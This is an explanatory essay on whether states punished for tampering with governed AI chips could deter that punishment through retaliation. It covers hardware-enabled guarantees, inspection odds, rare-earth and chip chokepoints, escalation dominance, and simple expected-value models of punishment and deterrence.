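# Retaliation by states punished for tampering with AI chips

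## What would be punished, and who might hit back?

AI chips are processors built to do the large amounts of arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. The largest models need many thousands of them, and very few companies can make the chips, so governments and researchers think controlling them could be a way to regulate AI. The United States already limits which countries may buy the best ones. Researchers have proposed going further, with international agreements that would let states check how other states use their chips. A governed AI chip, in the broad sense, is any AI chip whose use is restricted or monitored under a law or international agreement.

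Rules like these need a response to states that break them, usually a penalty that other states impose, such as a sanction, an export ban, or a blacklisting. The punished state may be able to retaliate by harming those states in return (Chinese law and officials call this a countermeasure), and the prospect of retaliation might deter them from punishing it at all. As of December 2026, no government has punished another for tampering with a governed AI chip. Anyone predicting what would happen has to reason from design papers, the history of arms control, and disputes over other issues.

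### The chip and its seal

The most fully worked-out design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI chip that shares a sealed enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor, which sits between the chip and the outside world and can read whatever passes in or out. The guarantee processor uses a secret key to sign statements about the chip's work, for example that the training of a model stayed below some total amount of computation. An outsider can trust the statement without seeing the model. The owner, or a group of states, could also set the guarantee processor to block forbidden work. If the enclosure detects an intrusion, it wipes the key and may also permanently disable the chip.

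*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 governance mechanisms by readiness. It lists physical inspection among those that states could use now, and flexHEG-based claims among those that still need research and development. It cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms of this general kind would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and then another 4 years before enough chips carry them.

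Tampering means altering a governed chip or its enclosure to escape restrictions or monitoring. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of protection. A tamper-proof measure makes tampering impossible for any relevant attacker, given their skills and budget. A tamper-resistant measure makes it too expensive for some attackers but not all. A tamper-evident measure doesn't prevent tampering, but lets an inspector detect it quickly and cheaply.

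Against a company trying to dodge a licence fee, resistance may be enough. Against a state it probably isn't, since a state can keep the chip in its own laboratory for as long as it likes. Ansari's view is that designers should stop aiming for absolute tamper-proofing there and settle for what the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) provides for nuclear material, which is a good chance that cheating leaves traces somebody will later find. It helps that physical attacks on individual chips scale badly, even for a state. (Ansari worries more about a state corrupting a whole production run at the source.)

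### From seals to inspections to penalties

Evidence of tampering is useful only if someone looks for it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, accept that the enclosure could not, at least at first, be considered perfectly tamper-proof against an owner with unrestricted access. They therefore want a registry of who owns each chip, and inspections at randomly chosen sites to check that the chips are still there and show no sign of interference. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, likewise treat physical access as a substitute for technology that isn't ready. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) adds remote video inspection as a cheaper but weaker follow-up to an in-person visit.

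Random checks are likely to catch large-scale cheating but will probably miss a single compromised device. For newly made devices, Aarne and Petrie suggest closely testing about one in every thousand. If testers examine a fraction $p$ of all devices and $n$ of the devices are compromised, the chance of testing at least one compromised device is $1-(1-p)^n$. With a thousand compromised devices, that chance is 63%. (The formula is mislabelled in its footnote as the chance that none gets sampled, but the 63% is right.) With a hundred it falls to about 10%, and with one to 0.1%. The same arithmetic applies to inspectors who pick chips at random in a data centre, provided they can recognise a doctored chip. They can also come back the next year.

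The number of chips a cheating state must tamper with depends on what it wants to do. According to Aarne and Petrie, training a forbidden model would take many compromised chips, while getting a powerful model out of the monitored system might take only one. So the violation that inspectors are least likely to catch could still be serious. A state weighing the risk will multiply the small chance of being caught by the consequences it expects if it is.

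Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that their section on defending the system is mostly about detection. They assume that "detectable attacks can then be deterred through various forms of retaliation", where "retaliation" means the penalty imposed on the cheat, not the cheat's response to it. Later they name some options: refusing further chip sales, other sanctions, or a general collapse in which the other parties stop complying too. They say a system could do without chip tracking and the punishment it supports only if every device were perfectly tamper-proof, the mechanism blocked every violation, and ungoverned chips posed no worry. They think this is very unlikely to be the case when states first rely on the technology.

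An appendix puts the assumption into a small model with two rival powers. Each values the agreement at 1. Winning an unrestricted AI race is worth $U(W)$, the race ends in catastrophe for both with probability $P(\text{doom})$, and whoever cheats first goes on to win with probability $P(W \mid D)$. Losing counts as zero, as does catastrophe. Neither side gains by cheating as long as

$$U(W)\,\bigl(1-P(\text{doom})\bigr)\,P(W \mid D) < 1.$$

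If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, a state needs roughly a 74% chance of winning before cheating is worthwhile. Fast detection keeps that chance closer to 50%, because the other side starts racing almost immediately.

In this model the injured side always responds, because Aarne and Petrie assume it does. If the first cheat would win 60% of the time and the other numbers stay the same, racing is worth 0.54 to the injured side, compared with 1 while the agreement held. The model gives no value for staying in the agreement and letting the violation pass, so it can't be used to judge whether responding is the better choice. Responding may well be better if the discovery is a secret data centre full of doctored chips, but tearing up the agreement over a few dozen broken seals seems strange. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that real conduct ranges from refusing one inspection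 to training a forbidden model in secret, while their model treats any detected breach as the end of the agreement. The model also leaves out retaliation by the cheat against whoever punishes it.

The companion paper comes closer to the difficulty. Petrie and colleagues mention "powerful states that can resist" punishment, and propose chips that enforce the rules by themselves for cases where deterrence fails. This is a reasonable answer for many violations, but it works less well for tampering, because a state that has successfully tampered with its chips has disabled that enforcement, and everyone else must rely on penalties again.

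Much of the related literature does not address how violations would be punished. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides an agreement into its rules, an institution that settles disputes and penalises violations, and the technical machinery, but covers only the machinery. Scher and Thiergart also set enforcement aside. That is reasonable for a technical paper. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) borrows from the chemical weapons regime, which it credits with "clear consequences for noncompliance". But the final recourse under that regime is the United Nations Security Council, where China, Russia and the United States each hold a veto.

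### Iklé's question

Arms controllers faced this problem when Washington was debating a nuclear test ban and most of the argument was about how to detect secret tests. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection deters a violator only if he fears that the consequences will outweigh his gains. He published the argument in *Foreign Affairs* the next year as "After Detection—What?". Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, quotes the article's central point, that even very good inspection will not deter a state that expects to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

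All three responses also apply to chips. A state cut off from foreign chips might circumvent the ban by smuggling, or absorb it by relying on its own chips. It could also discourage the reaction by having a credible way to hit back, which would make others afraid to punish it even if it never retaliated.

Iklé also distinguished measures that only restore the situation before the violation from measures that leave the violator worse off. Restoration deters poorly because the cheat either gets away with it or ends up where he started, which Iklé summed up as "heads you lose, tails we're even". A chip agreement can easily end up with only restorative measures. For example, the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) requires chips to be powered off, and kept off under supervision, if their use cannot be verified well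 enough. That is a sensible precaution, but if it were the whole response, a state caught tampering would lose little beyond the chips it had tampered with.

Going further also hurts the punisher. Iklé thought that states would have to show they were ready for a "double sacrifice" of higher defence spending and the risk of a sharper arms race. He expected them to hold back, since the injured party might have long-term policies it cared about more than "countering an accomplished evasion". He was writing about two blocs that traded little with each other. When states buy each other's goods, the punisher can also face shortages, for example at its car factories.

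Roberts found that enforcement had improved somewhat by 2001. Treaties now had standing bodies to handle complaints, and the American negotiator Robert Gallucci credited sanctions with helping to shift North Korea's position in the nuclear crisis of the 1990s. Roberts also noticed that states may be unwilling to enforce a treaty when the cheating doesn't endanger them. Middle Eastern states had shown little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states had shown little interest in Iraq's.

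### Who is involved, and what they could do

The enforcing state is the state, or group of states, that detects a violation and considers a penalty, and the targeted state is the one it would penalise. Most writers have the United States and China in mind. Scher and Thiergart say their report can be read as describing how those two governments would check on each other, so in principle either could be the enforcing state or the targeted one.

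Inspectors, who may work for an international body, a government or a private testing firm, make the finding on which a penalty is based. Chip firms, of which there are few, would have to carry out an export ban and would lose the sales. Nvidia leads in design, the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory. Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost all of the world's most advanced logic chips, as Koopmanschap and Barten note. A ban on supplying chips therefore needs Taiwan's cooperation, and usually that of allies such as the Netherlands and South Korea.

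The targeted state, for its part, could do several things:

- It could withhold goods that others cannot quickly replace, as China has done with rare earths, the 17 metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons.
- It could blacklist, investigate or fine foreign firms, including those that inspect or test chips.
- It could seize the assets of foreign companies on its soil, or stop them from selling up and leaving.
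- It could answer in kind, with tariffs or export bans of its own.
- It could single out a smaller ally of the enforcing state and make an example of it.
- It could put economic or military pressure on Taiwan, and so on everyone's supply of chips.
- It could expel the inspectors and walk out of the agreement.

### How far the comparison cases reach

States have done most of these things before, but never over chip tampering. Those cases differ from tampering in what the punished state had violated, how clear the proof was, and who bore the penalty.

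| Case | What was violated | Proof | Who bore the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering with governed chips (hypothetical) | An agreement, or a condition of sale | Physical traces, missing chips or a refused inspection | A state, or firms under its control |
| US–China disputes, 2025–2026 | Mostly no shared agreement; US controls rest on security concerns | Often no finding of a breach needed | Chiefly firms, sometimes whole sectors |
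| Sanctions on Russia after 2022 | The ban on invading another state | Visible to everyone | The state, its banks, firms and individuals |
| Iraq and North Korea in the 1990s | Arms-control obligations | Inspections and intelligence | Two states far weaker than their accusers |

China never agreed to the American export controls, so it can present its countermeasures as a reply to an unprovoked restriction. A state that had signed a chip agreement and then broken it would find it harder to make that case, and might retaliate less freely for fear of losing the support of sympathetic governments. The disputes of 2025 and 2026 could therefore overstate the danger of retaliation. They would be quite a close comparison, though, if the rule the state broke were only an American condition of sale.

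Tampering with chips would be harder to prove than an invasion like Russia's of Ukraine, because states could argue about who broke a seal and why. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even a small rate of false alerts would become a real nuisance across thousands of chips. Aarne and Petrie describe a government that lets some of its chips "go missing" and can still deny involvement. A state may also refuse an inspection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an agreement could treat refusal as a sign of a violation, or as a violation in its own right. That would help, but allies would still have to decide how much they were willing to sacrifice to punish a refusal. Roberts recalls that many of Washington's friends stopped trusting its evidence after it failed to make the case for "Yellow Rain", the Soviet chemical and biological attacks it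 alleged in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. He suspects that some of them also found it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to join sanctions.

Iraq and North Korea are the closest precedents for the offence because both were states punished for breaking arms-control commitments, but neither could damage its accusers' industries as China can. The American measures against Chinese companies are closer in that respect, but they penalised firms, and governments can relist or delist a firm as part of a trade bargain without anyone admitting wrongdoing. A finding of tampering under an international agreement would more likely name the state itself, since Aarne and Petrie expect the main attackers to be the participating states.

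## What gives a punished state the power to hit back?

Unlike Iraq and North Korea, China sells things that foreign factories depend on and cannot quickly get elsewhere. That gives it counter-leverage, the ability to threaten damaging retaliation. The United States also has a good deal of counter-leverage and might use it if it were caught tampering.

### Hubs and the states that control them

Much of the discussion of this kind of power starts from a theory by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman (2019), who describe the world economy as a set of networks connecting nodes such as banks, internet exchanges and firms. New nodes tend to connect to those that already have many connections, because the customers and information are there. Over time a few nodes become hubs that carry most of the traffic. Businesses build such networks for efficiency, but a hub usually falls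 under some state's jurisdiction, and that state may be able to give it orders.

When a state uses its control of a network's hub to coerce others, Farrell and Newman call it "weaponized interdependence". The state can read what passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect. It can also shut others out of the hub or penalise them for using it, which they call the chokepoint effect. Both require legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions able to use that authority. The United States and its allies could both monitor SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks arrange international transfers, and cut others off from it, provided they agreed. On the internet, the United States could collect information without its allies' consent, but it had no domestic institutions for cutting other states off.

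*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its place in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. By that definition, a state can benefit from a chokepoint without closing it, as long as others believe it might.

The theory fits minerals less well than banking. Farrell and Newman wrote that trade in commodities with many suppliers probably wouldn't work this way, and they treated reliance on one state for a particular good as a separate, older source of power. Many countries have rare-earth ore, but few firms outside China have the equipment or know-how to refine it. In *The Weaponized World Economy* (Foreign Affairs, 2025), Farrell and Newman attribute China's power to its dominance of the whole system for extracting and processing the minerals, since it has no complete monopoly on the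 minerals themselves.

The essay also updates the theory. In 2019 the United States was usually the state doing the coercing, but by 2025 it was "discovering what it is like to have others do unto it". China threatened to cut rare-earth supplies to Japan in 2010 but lacked the means to exploit the chokepoint systematically. It built those means after Washington turned export controls on ZTE and Huawei, two Chinese telecoms companies. China's 2020 export control law copied the basic elements of the American system, and rules on goods with both civilian and military uses followed in 2024. The controls also show Chinese officials who is buying what, which gives China some of the panopticon effect too. Meanwhile, the United States was cutting staff at the offices that run its own sanctions and export controls.

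### Which dependencies make usable weapons?

Countries depend on each other for many goods, but most of these dependencies are useless for coercion. Fishman (2026), in *How to Fight an Economic War*, sets three conditions for a dependency to be a real chokepoint. One country, or a coalition of close allies, must have a near-monopoly. Buyers must have no short-term substitute. Using the chokepoint must hurt the target far more than it hurts the user.

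American tariffs are weak leverage because the United States has no monopoly as a buyer. It takes only about 13% of the world's imports, so exporters can sell elsewhere. Medical masks gave China little leverage because the United States could replace them. China supplied roughly three-quarters of American mask imports in January 2020, but American factories quadrupled their output of N95 masks within a year. Tariffs on Canada hurt the United States too much relative to Canada, because American refineries, power grids and carmakers need what Canada sells.

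Advanced AI chips and refined rare earths come much closer to meeting all three conditions, judging by figures from Fishman, Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, the research group Epoch AI, and the International Energy Agency's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026).

| Condition | American AI chips | Chinese rare earths |
|---|---|---|
| Near monopoly | Nvidia shipped 65.5% of the computing capacity from five leading makers in late 2025, and the four American makers together about 97% (from Voronoi's counts) | The IEA puts the top refiner's share at 85% in 2025, down from over 90% in 2023 |
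| No quick substitute | Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030 | A mining project typically takes nine years to reach production; Fishman cites two years as an optimistic target for breaking China's leverage |
| More pain for the target | American firms lose sales, and China gets less computing power | China earned about $3.4 billion from exports in 2024; Fishman cites a possible American loss of over $600 billion |

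Fishman gives Nvidia a higher share, over 85% of the AI chip market. The two figures probably differ in what they count, since Google and Amazon use many of their chips in their own data centres. The combined American share matters more for a penalty than Nvidia's share, because Washington can apply export controls to all four companies.

China's share also rises at each stage of the supply chain. According to the IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*, in 2024 China mined 60% of the world's rare earths used in magnets, refined 91% of the world's supply, and made 94% of the high-performance magnets. A new mine in Australia or the United States therefore does little to reduce a carmaker's dependence on China if the ore still goes there for processing.

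The $600 billion figure comes from researchers at the US Geological Survey, who estimated that losing 30% of the supply of one rare earth, neodymium, would cut American GDP by 2.2%. The IEA estimates that $6.5 trillion of annual production outside China would be at risk if China fully enforced the controls it announced, and then postponed, in October 2025. This is probably a ceiling, because it is the value of the goods that depend on the materials, and manufacturers who run short will redesign products and look for other suppliers. But even if the American loss were only a hundredth of the Geological Survey estimate, it would still exceed China's total earnings from these exports in 2024.

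Chips and magnets also differ in how fast a cutoff hurts. A country that can't buy new AI chips can keep using the ones it has. A car factory uses up magnets every day, and when China restricted magnet exports in April 2025, some manufacturers ran short within weeks. So if the penalty for tampering were a chip ban and the retaliation a magnet ban, the retaliation would probably cause harm first.

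A chip ban also threatens only states that are still buying, so a state that already can't get the best chips has less to lose from being caught tampering with the ones it has. Fishman distinguishes using a chokepoint to deter an action from using it to weaken a rival. Deterrence works best if the rival stays dependent and the cutoff is held in reserve, while weakening a rival works best if the cutoff comes immediately. Washington has wavered between the two aims with China.

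### How long does the advantage last?

Stockpiles delay the effects of losing foreign supplies. In 2024 and 2025 Huawei built up large stocks of foreign chip components, some of them smuggled. Its leading chip of 2025 contained processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to a teardown. In Epoch AI's model, the stockpile runs out in 2026. Huawei will still make about 1.5 million AI chips this year, but their combined computing power will be less than 4% of what Nvidia ships. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even with ten times as much smuggled memory as China's entire usable domestic supply in 2028, it would reach only about 11%.

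Rare earths are easier to store, because industry needs them in small amounts. The IEA estimates that a reserve covering a year of exposed imports for all countries outside China would have a net operating cost of around $200 million, which looks like a bargain. A reserve wouldn't end the dependence, but a government that could hold out for a year would be much harder to frighten than one whose car factories would close within a month.

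Replacing Chinese supply would be slow and expensive. The IEA estimates that meeting demand for magnet rare earths outside China would take about $60 billion of investment over ten years. In its 2026 outlook, the IEA found that critical mineral refineries outside the dominant country cost from 20% to over 150% more to build and, on average, about 50% more to run. Specialised equipment is also scarce. Only one supplier outside China makes the machines for one process that improves magnets, and they reportedly cost more than ten times as much as Chinese ones.

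Governments have started paying for alternatives to Chinese supply. *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's research institute BOFIT, reports that the United States has guaranteed MP Materials, which runs the country's only rare-earth mine, at least $110 per kilogram for its main product for ten years. In June 2026 the G7 countries agreed that by 2030 no single country outside the group should control more than 60% of the supply of rare earths and permanent magnets. That target is ambitious, because the IEA expects the top refiner to have a 70% share in 2035 even if planned projects open on time. Also in June, China added MP Materials and another American producer, USA Rare Earth, to its export control list, which may make it harder for them to buy Chinese processing equipment.

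Magnets are the hardest part of the rare-earth supply chain to build outside China. Planned magnet production outside China in 2035 is only a third of planned mine output there, so much of the new ore may still have to go to China. Countries can also use less, as Japan did when it cut its demand for rare earths by 30% after its 2010 supply scare. Higher prices would burden consumers little, since a tripling of rare-earth prices would add about 0.1% to the cost of a car. But new plants are hard to finance because investors want committed buyers before they build, and buyers want to see a plant working before they commit.

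Fishman warns that each use of a chokepoint gives other countries, including those that weren't targeted, more reason to escape it. In 2015, China launched its own system for clearing international payments after seeing the United States shut Russian firms out of parts of the financial system over Crimea. The Chinese system now has about 1,700 participating institutions, far fewer than SWIFT, but China wants it mainly as insurance.

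The same thing seems to be happening with chips. Nvidia says it had 95% of the Chinese market before the American controls. By 2025 it had 55% and Chinese makers had 41%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*, and Forkast puts Nvidia's share at 8% in 2026. But these figures reflect what Chinese companies are allowed to buy more than what China can make. Washington restricts sales, Beijing pushes data centres to use domestic chips, and a count of chips gives weak and strong ones equal weight. China's share of rare-earth refining has also fallen, but refineries take years to plan and build, so most of the fall by 2025 can hardly be a response to that year's controls.

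Diversification therefore harms a state that retaliates, but most of the harm comes years later, so a government in a crisis may not give it much weight.

### Does escalation dominance apply to trade?

Arguments about whether Washington or Beijing would win an economic fight often depend on "escalation dominance", an idea the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn developed in his 1965 book *On Escalation*. Kahn pictured conflict as a ladder with 44 rungs, from the first signs of a crisis up to all-out nuclear war, and defined escalation dominance as a capacity that gives one side "marked advantages in a given region of the escalation ladder". Morgan (2012) explains in *Dancing with the Bear* that the dominant side can escalate in ways that hurt its opponent, while the opponent has no reply that would improve its own position. Once the weaker side sees this, it should stop escalating.

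Miles (2018), who worked on deterrence policy under Obama and Trump, defines dominance more strictly in *Escalation Dominance in America's Oldest New Nuclear Strategy*. Miles argues that a state doesn't have dominance if it is stronger on some rungs but its opponent is stronger on others, because whichever side is losing will be tempted to move to a rung where it does better. Two rivals can't both have dominance in this sense. Even a state that has it may not get its way, since a weaker opponent might escalate anyway, betting that the stronger one will give up rather than accept the losses needed to win.

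This applies quite well to trade. The United States buys more from China than it sells there, so it can put tariffs on more goods, and China has a strong reason to respond with something other than tariffs. The ladder fits trade poorly, because it's hard to say whether blacklisting a drone maker is a higher or lower rung than a 10% tariff, and the two governments may not agree. Morgan makes the same criticism of the ladder in real wars, where adversaries often misread each other's moves and sometimes escalate without realising it. He also cites Iklé's later point that the ladder leaves out time, since a side that can't win quickly may win by prolonging the conflict.

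Dominance is also harder to keep with economic weapons than with missiles, because economic weapons hurt the user's own companies from the first day and weaken as the target finds other suppliers. Each side's ability to endure harm matters as much as its ability to inflict it. Derasat's *Why escalation dominance is not formal game theory but is still useful* (2026) includes endurance in its definition of dominance, which fits trade better than Kahn's. The United States and China could each have dominance in Kahn's sense over a different part of the ladder, but probably neither has it in Miles's sense.

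### Washington or Beijing?

According to the economist Adam Posen, the Trump administration believed in April 2025 that it had escalation dominance over any country with which the United States runs a trade deficit. Posen, who heads the Peterson Institute for International Economics, argued in Foreign Affairs that China had the advantage, because it would lose sales while the United States would lose goods it couldn't easily replace. *Trade wars to cost US dearly, warns Peterson Institute researcher* (China Daily, 2025) summarises his argument. Kyle Chan, an analyst of Chinese industry quoted by Econlib, thinks neither side has escalation dominance, because both have already gone far beyond trade measures.

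Those who favour Beijing's chances mainly cite the fact that within months Washington had cut tariffs and eased some technology controls, and rare earths started flowing again. That is strong evidence about the short run, but some of the pain Americans felt that spring had another cause. According to an essay carried by WITA, a trade association in Washington, the shortages came from the United States "choking itself" with extreme tariffs on goods its own factories needed. A ban on selling chips to China would not by itself cause shortages in America, so Washington would start from a stronger position than it did in 2025.

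Fishman thinks the pessimists underrate American leverage. He points to the dollar, advanced chip technology and jet engines, which he considers much harder to replace than rare-earth refineries, since refining is dirty and expensive but well understood. His main precedent is ZTE. In 2018 American export controls brought the company to a near standstill within weeks, and it survived because Xi Jinping asked Trump for a reprieve. The case shows what the controls can do to one firm, but China didn't yet have its export control law, and the shock of the case was one reason it built the system it now uses to hit back.

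Fishman accepts that Washington has backed down, but attributes this to a low tolerance for pain, with the White House retreating whenever markets fall or fears of recession grow. The reason may not matter much to Beijing, which has little to fear from a weapon that Washington won't use. But tolerance can change, and it depends on the cause. In 2022, polls found that most Americans would accept higher fuel prices to punish Russia for invading Ukraine, though Biden held back from aggressive sanctions on Russian oil. Voters might put up with a good deal to stop a secret training run on thousands of doctored chips, but probably much less over a refused inspection.

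## How does expected retaliation enter the decision to punish?

When inspectors find doctored chips, the enforcing state has to decide whether a penalty is worth its cost, and that cost may include retaliation. Let $B$ be the value of punishing, and $C$ the direct cost of the penalty to the state that imposes it, such as lost chip sales. Let $r$ be the chance that the targeted state retaliates, and $R$ the harm this would do. A state that weighs expected gains against expected costs punishes if

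$$B > C + rR.$$

The violator has to think about this before it tampers. It stands to gain $G$. The chance that inspectors catch it is $d$, the chance that the enforcing state then punishes it is $q$, and the penalty would cost it $S$. It tampers if

$$G > dqS.$$

Retaliation doesn't appear in the second formula, but it affects $q$. The more the enforcing state fears retaliation, the less likely it is to punish, and the safer tampering becomes.

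### An example with invented numbers

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities for AI chips. Let $B=20$, $C=5$ and $r=0.5$. If the harm from retaliation would be $R=40$, the expected loss from punishing is $5 + 0.5 \times 40 = 25$, which is more than $B$, so the state does not punish. If $R=20$, the expected loss is only 15, so the state punishes. The expected loss equals $B$ at $R=30$.

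Suppose that inspectors catch 80% of violations, and that the violator gains 30 from tampering and loses 100 if punished. The expected penalty is $80q$, so the violator refrains from tampering only if $q$ exceeds 0.375. Perfect inspections would lower that threshold only to 0.30. The table gives the expected penalty for other combinations, and tampering is worthwhile for the violator wherever that penalty is below 30.

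| Chance of punishment once caught | 50% detection | 80% detection | 100% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| 40% | 20 | 32 | 40 |
| 80% | 40 | 64 | 80 |

In the top row, no improvement in detection is enough, because $d$ can't go above 1. Better inspections could still help indirectly by changing $q$, if clearer evidence made the enforcing state more willing to act.

With perfect detection and a 10% chance of punishment, the violator's loss from the penalty would have to exceed 300 to deter tampering. But a heavier penalty usually does more harm to the state that imposes it and gives the targeted state more reason to retaliate, so the enforcing state becomes less likely to use it. If doubling the penalty halves the chance of punishment, the violator's expected loss stays the same.

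If the violator knew exactly what the enforcing state expected to gain and lose by punishing, it would know whether punishment was coming, and $q$ would be either 0 or 1. In practice it has to guess. Suppose it thinks the enforcing state's estimate of $R$ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 10 and 60. The enforcing state punishes if $R$ is below 30, so $q$ is 20/50, or 0.4, which is just enough to deter. Now suppose the violator gains control of another mineral that the enforcing state needs, and the range rises to between 20 and 70. Then $q$ falls to 0.2, the expected penalty falls to 16, and tampering becomes worthwhile. Even perfect inspections would raise the expected penalty only to 20.

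Gaining that kind of leverage is a way to discourage the reaction, in Iklé's terms. Circumventing or absorbing a penalty instead lowers $S$.

### Might the threat be a bluff?

Retaliation also hurts the state that retaliates. A government loses almost nothing by threatening to stop magnet exports, but if it stops them, its own exporters lose sales, and the penalty may stay in place anyway. So when the enforcing state estimates $r$, it shouldn't assume that the other side will carry out its threats.

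A government deciding whether to punish chip tampering shouldn't dismiss threats of retaliation just because they would be expensive to carry out. In *Sanctions, Countersanctions, and Power*, Mertens points out that retaliation would make no sense if both governments had complete information and cared only about economic and policy results. If retaliation were going to change the first government's mind, that government would have foreseen this and never imposed the sanctions. Mertens explains actual retaliation partly by reputation. Leaders can gain support at home by standing firm, and they may want to deter other states from imposing sanctions later. They can get both benefits even if the original penalty is never lifted.

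The size of the threat also affects the decision. A threat to delay export licences for a few months is easier to believe than a threat to end exports altogether, because carrying it out would do the threatening state little harm. In the formula, an 80% chance of losing 10 is an expected loss of 8, and a 10% chance of losing 100 is an expected loss of 10. A small, believable threat might therefore deter a government from punishing about as much as a huge one that is probably a bluff.

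Earlier studies that Mertens cites found that states with larger economies are more likely to retaliate. Yet in 21% of sanctions cases, the states imposing the sanctions were materially weaker than their target, even combined. The risk of retaliation therefore doesn't stop every government that has reason to fear it, though the figure doesn't show how many others it did stop.

### Precedent and doubtful evidence

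The formulas treat each violation as a separate event, but a state that lets one pass may invite more. In the example with $R=40$, punishing leaves the enforcing state 5 worse off. If ignoring the violation would lead to further violations that harm it by more than 5, it should punish. A targeted state that accepts one penalty quietly may likewise expect more of them, which gives it a reason to retaliate even at a loss and can make retaliation more likely.

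The example also assumes that the enforcing state is sure the other state broke the seals. Suppose that it is only 70% sure, and that it gains nothing by punishing an innocent state. The expected value of punishing falls from 20 to 14. Even with the milder retaliation, $R=20$, the expected cost is 15, so the state waits. It would need to be at least 75% sure to punish, and more than that if punishing an innocent state also did harm.

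Waiting for better evidence can thus be reasonable, but it can also be a reluctant government's excuse, and outsiders will find it hard to tell which. Sometimes the reluctance affects the finding itself. *The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner, 1999) describes how the Carter administration declined to call any country a "gross violator" of human rights, because the label would have triggered sanctions required by law. The same could happen with chips if a government had to approve its inspectors' report before anyone could act on it. The model treats $d$ and $q$ as separate numbers, but a government that dreads having to punish may prefer not to reach a finding.

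### Why rivals punish more and gain less

The main question of Drezner's book is why some sanctions extract concessions and others don't. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, United Nations sanctions cost it about half its pre-war national product, but it still refused to give up any Kuwaiti territory. A year later the United States withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel over the building of settlements. Israel's prime minister refused to yield and lost the 1992 election, and his successor agreed to freeze new settlements. The American pressure won this concession even though it did far less economic damage than the sanctions on Iraq and had no military threat behind it.

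Drezner explains the difference by how much future conflict the two sides expect. A state that gives in to a rival gives up something now and enters the next dispute with less leverage and a weaker reputation. An ally has less reason to worry about the next dispute. Expecting conflict also makes a state more willing to sanction a rival, even if the sanctions hurt it nearly as much as the target. So sanctions between rivals should be more common but achieve less than sanctions between allies.

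Drezner set this out as a game-theoretic model and tested it statistically on existing records of sanctions, mostly from the Cold War. Case studies covered Russia's pressure on the 14 other former Soviet republics in the 1990s. Russia was far stronger than any of them, but it coerced its adversaries more often and got more from its allies. Drezner also compared American efforts to stop the two Koreas from developing nuclear weapons. South Korea gave way in the 1970s under the threat of sanctions, but North Korea would not meet all the American demands in the 1990s without substantial inducements.

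The evidence has weaknesses, some of which Drezner acknowledges. The model takes expectations of conflict as given, although a sanctions dispute may make two countries expect more conflict. Drezner mostly judges those expectations by whether states are allies or adversaries, which works poorly for countries that are neither. The outcomes of the Russian cases were still provisional when the book appeared.

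The theory suggests that Washington would be quite willing to punish Beijing for tampering with chips, but that Beijing would be unlikely to readmit inspectors or hand over the doctored chips in response. But Drezner measures success by concessions, and a penalty can deter without producing any. If losing access to new chips hurts a violator more than tampering helped it, other states may decide not to tamper even if the violator concedes nothing. More worryingly, the theory predicts that a state won't try to coerce an ally unless the ally would suffer much more than the state itself, so an ally caught tampering might face no penalty.

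### Sanctions that stop at a threat

Counting mainly the sanctions that governments imposed leaves out many of the successes, because a country that believes a threat of sanctions, and would rather give in than suffer them, has every reason to give in before they start. In the 1990s most scholars thought sanctions rarely worked. The standard database, compiled by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, gave a success rate of 34%, which the political scientist Robert Pape cut to 5% after reviewing the same cases. Only five of the database's 116 cases ended at the threat stage.

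*The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner, 2003) looked for those successes in American disputes over trade, labour and the environment. Threats in security disputes are often made in private, but American law sets out formal steps for threatening sanctions in these other fields, which leaves a record. Success meant that the other country changed its behaviour in practice, and also its laws where the dispute was about laws.

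| Subject of the dispute | Cases | Success when the US only threatened | Success when it imposed sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade barriers | 86 | 56% | 33% |
| Labour standards | 33 | 58% | 0% |
| Environmental rules | 76 | 92% | 53% |
| All | 195 | 67% | 42% |

The difference for trade barriers could be chance (it just misses the 10% significance level), and the United States imposed sanctions in only seven of the labour cases, but the overall pattern is strong. Disputes over fishing nets may reveal little about disputes over national security, where states may resist harder. Drezner replies that harder resistance would lower the success rate of threats and sanctions alike, without removing the difference between them. That seems right but incomplete, because a government may also hold out against a rival's threat to avoid losing face, which is hardly a concern with fishing nets.

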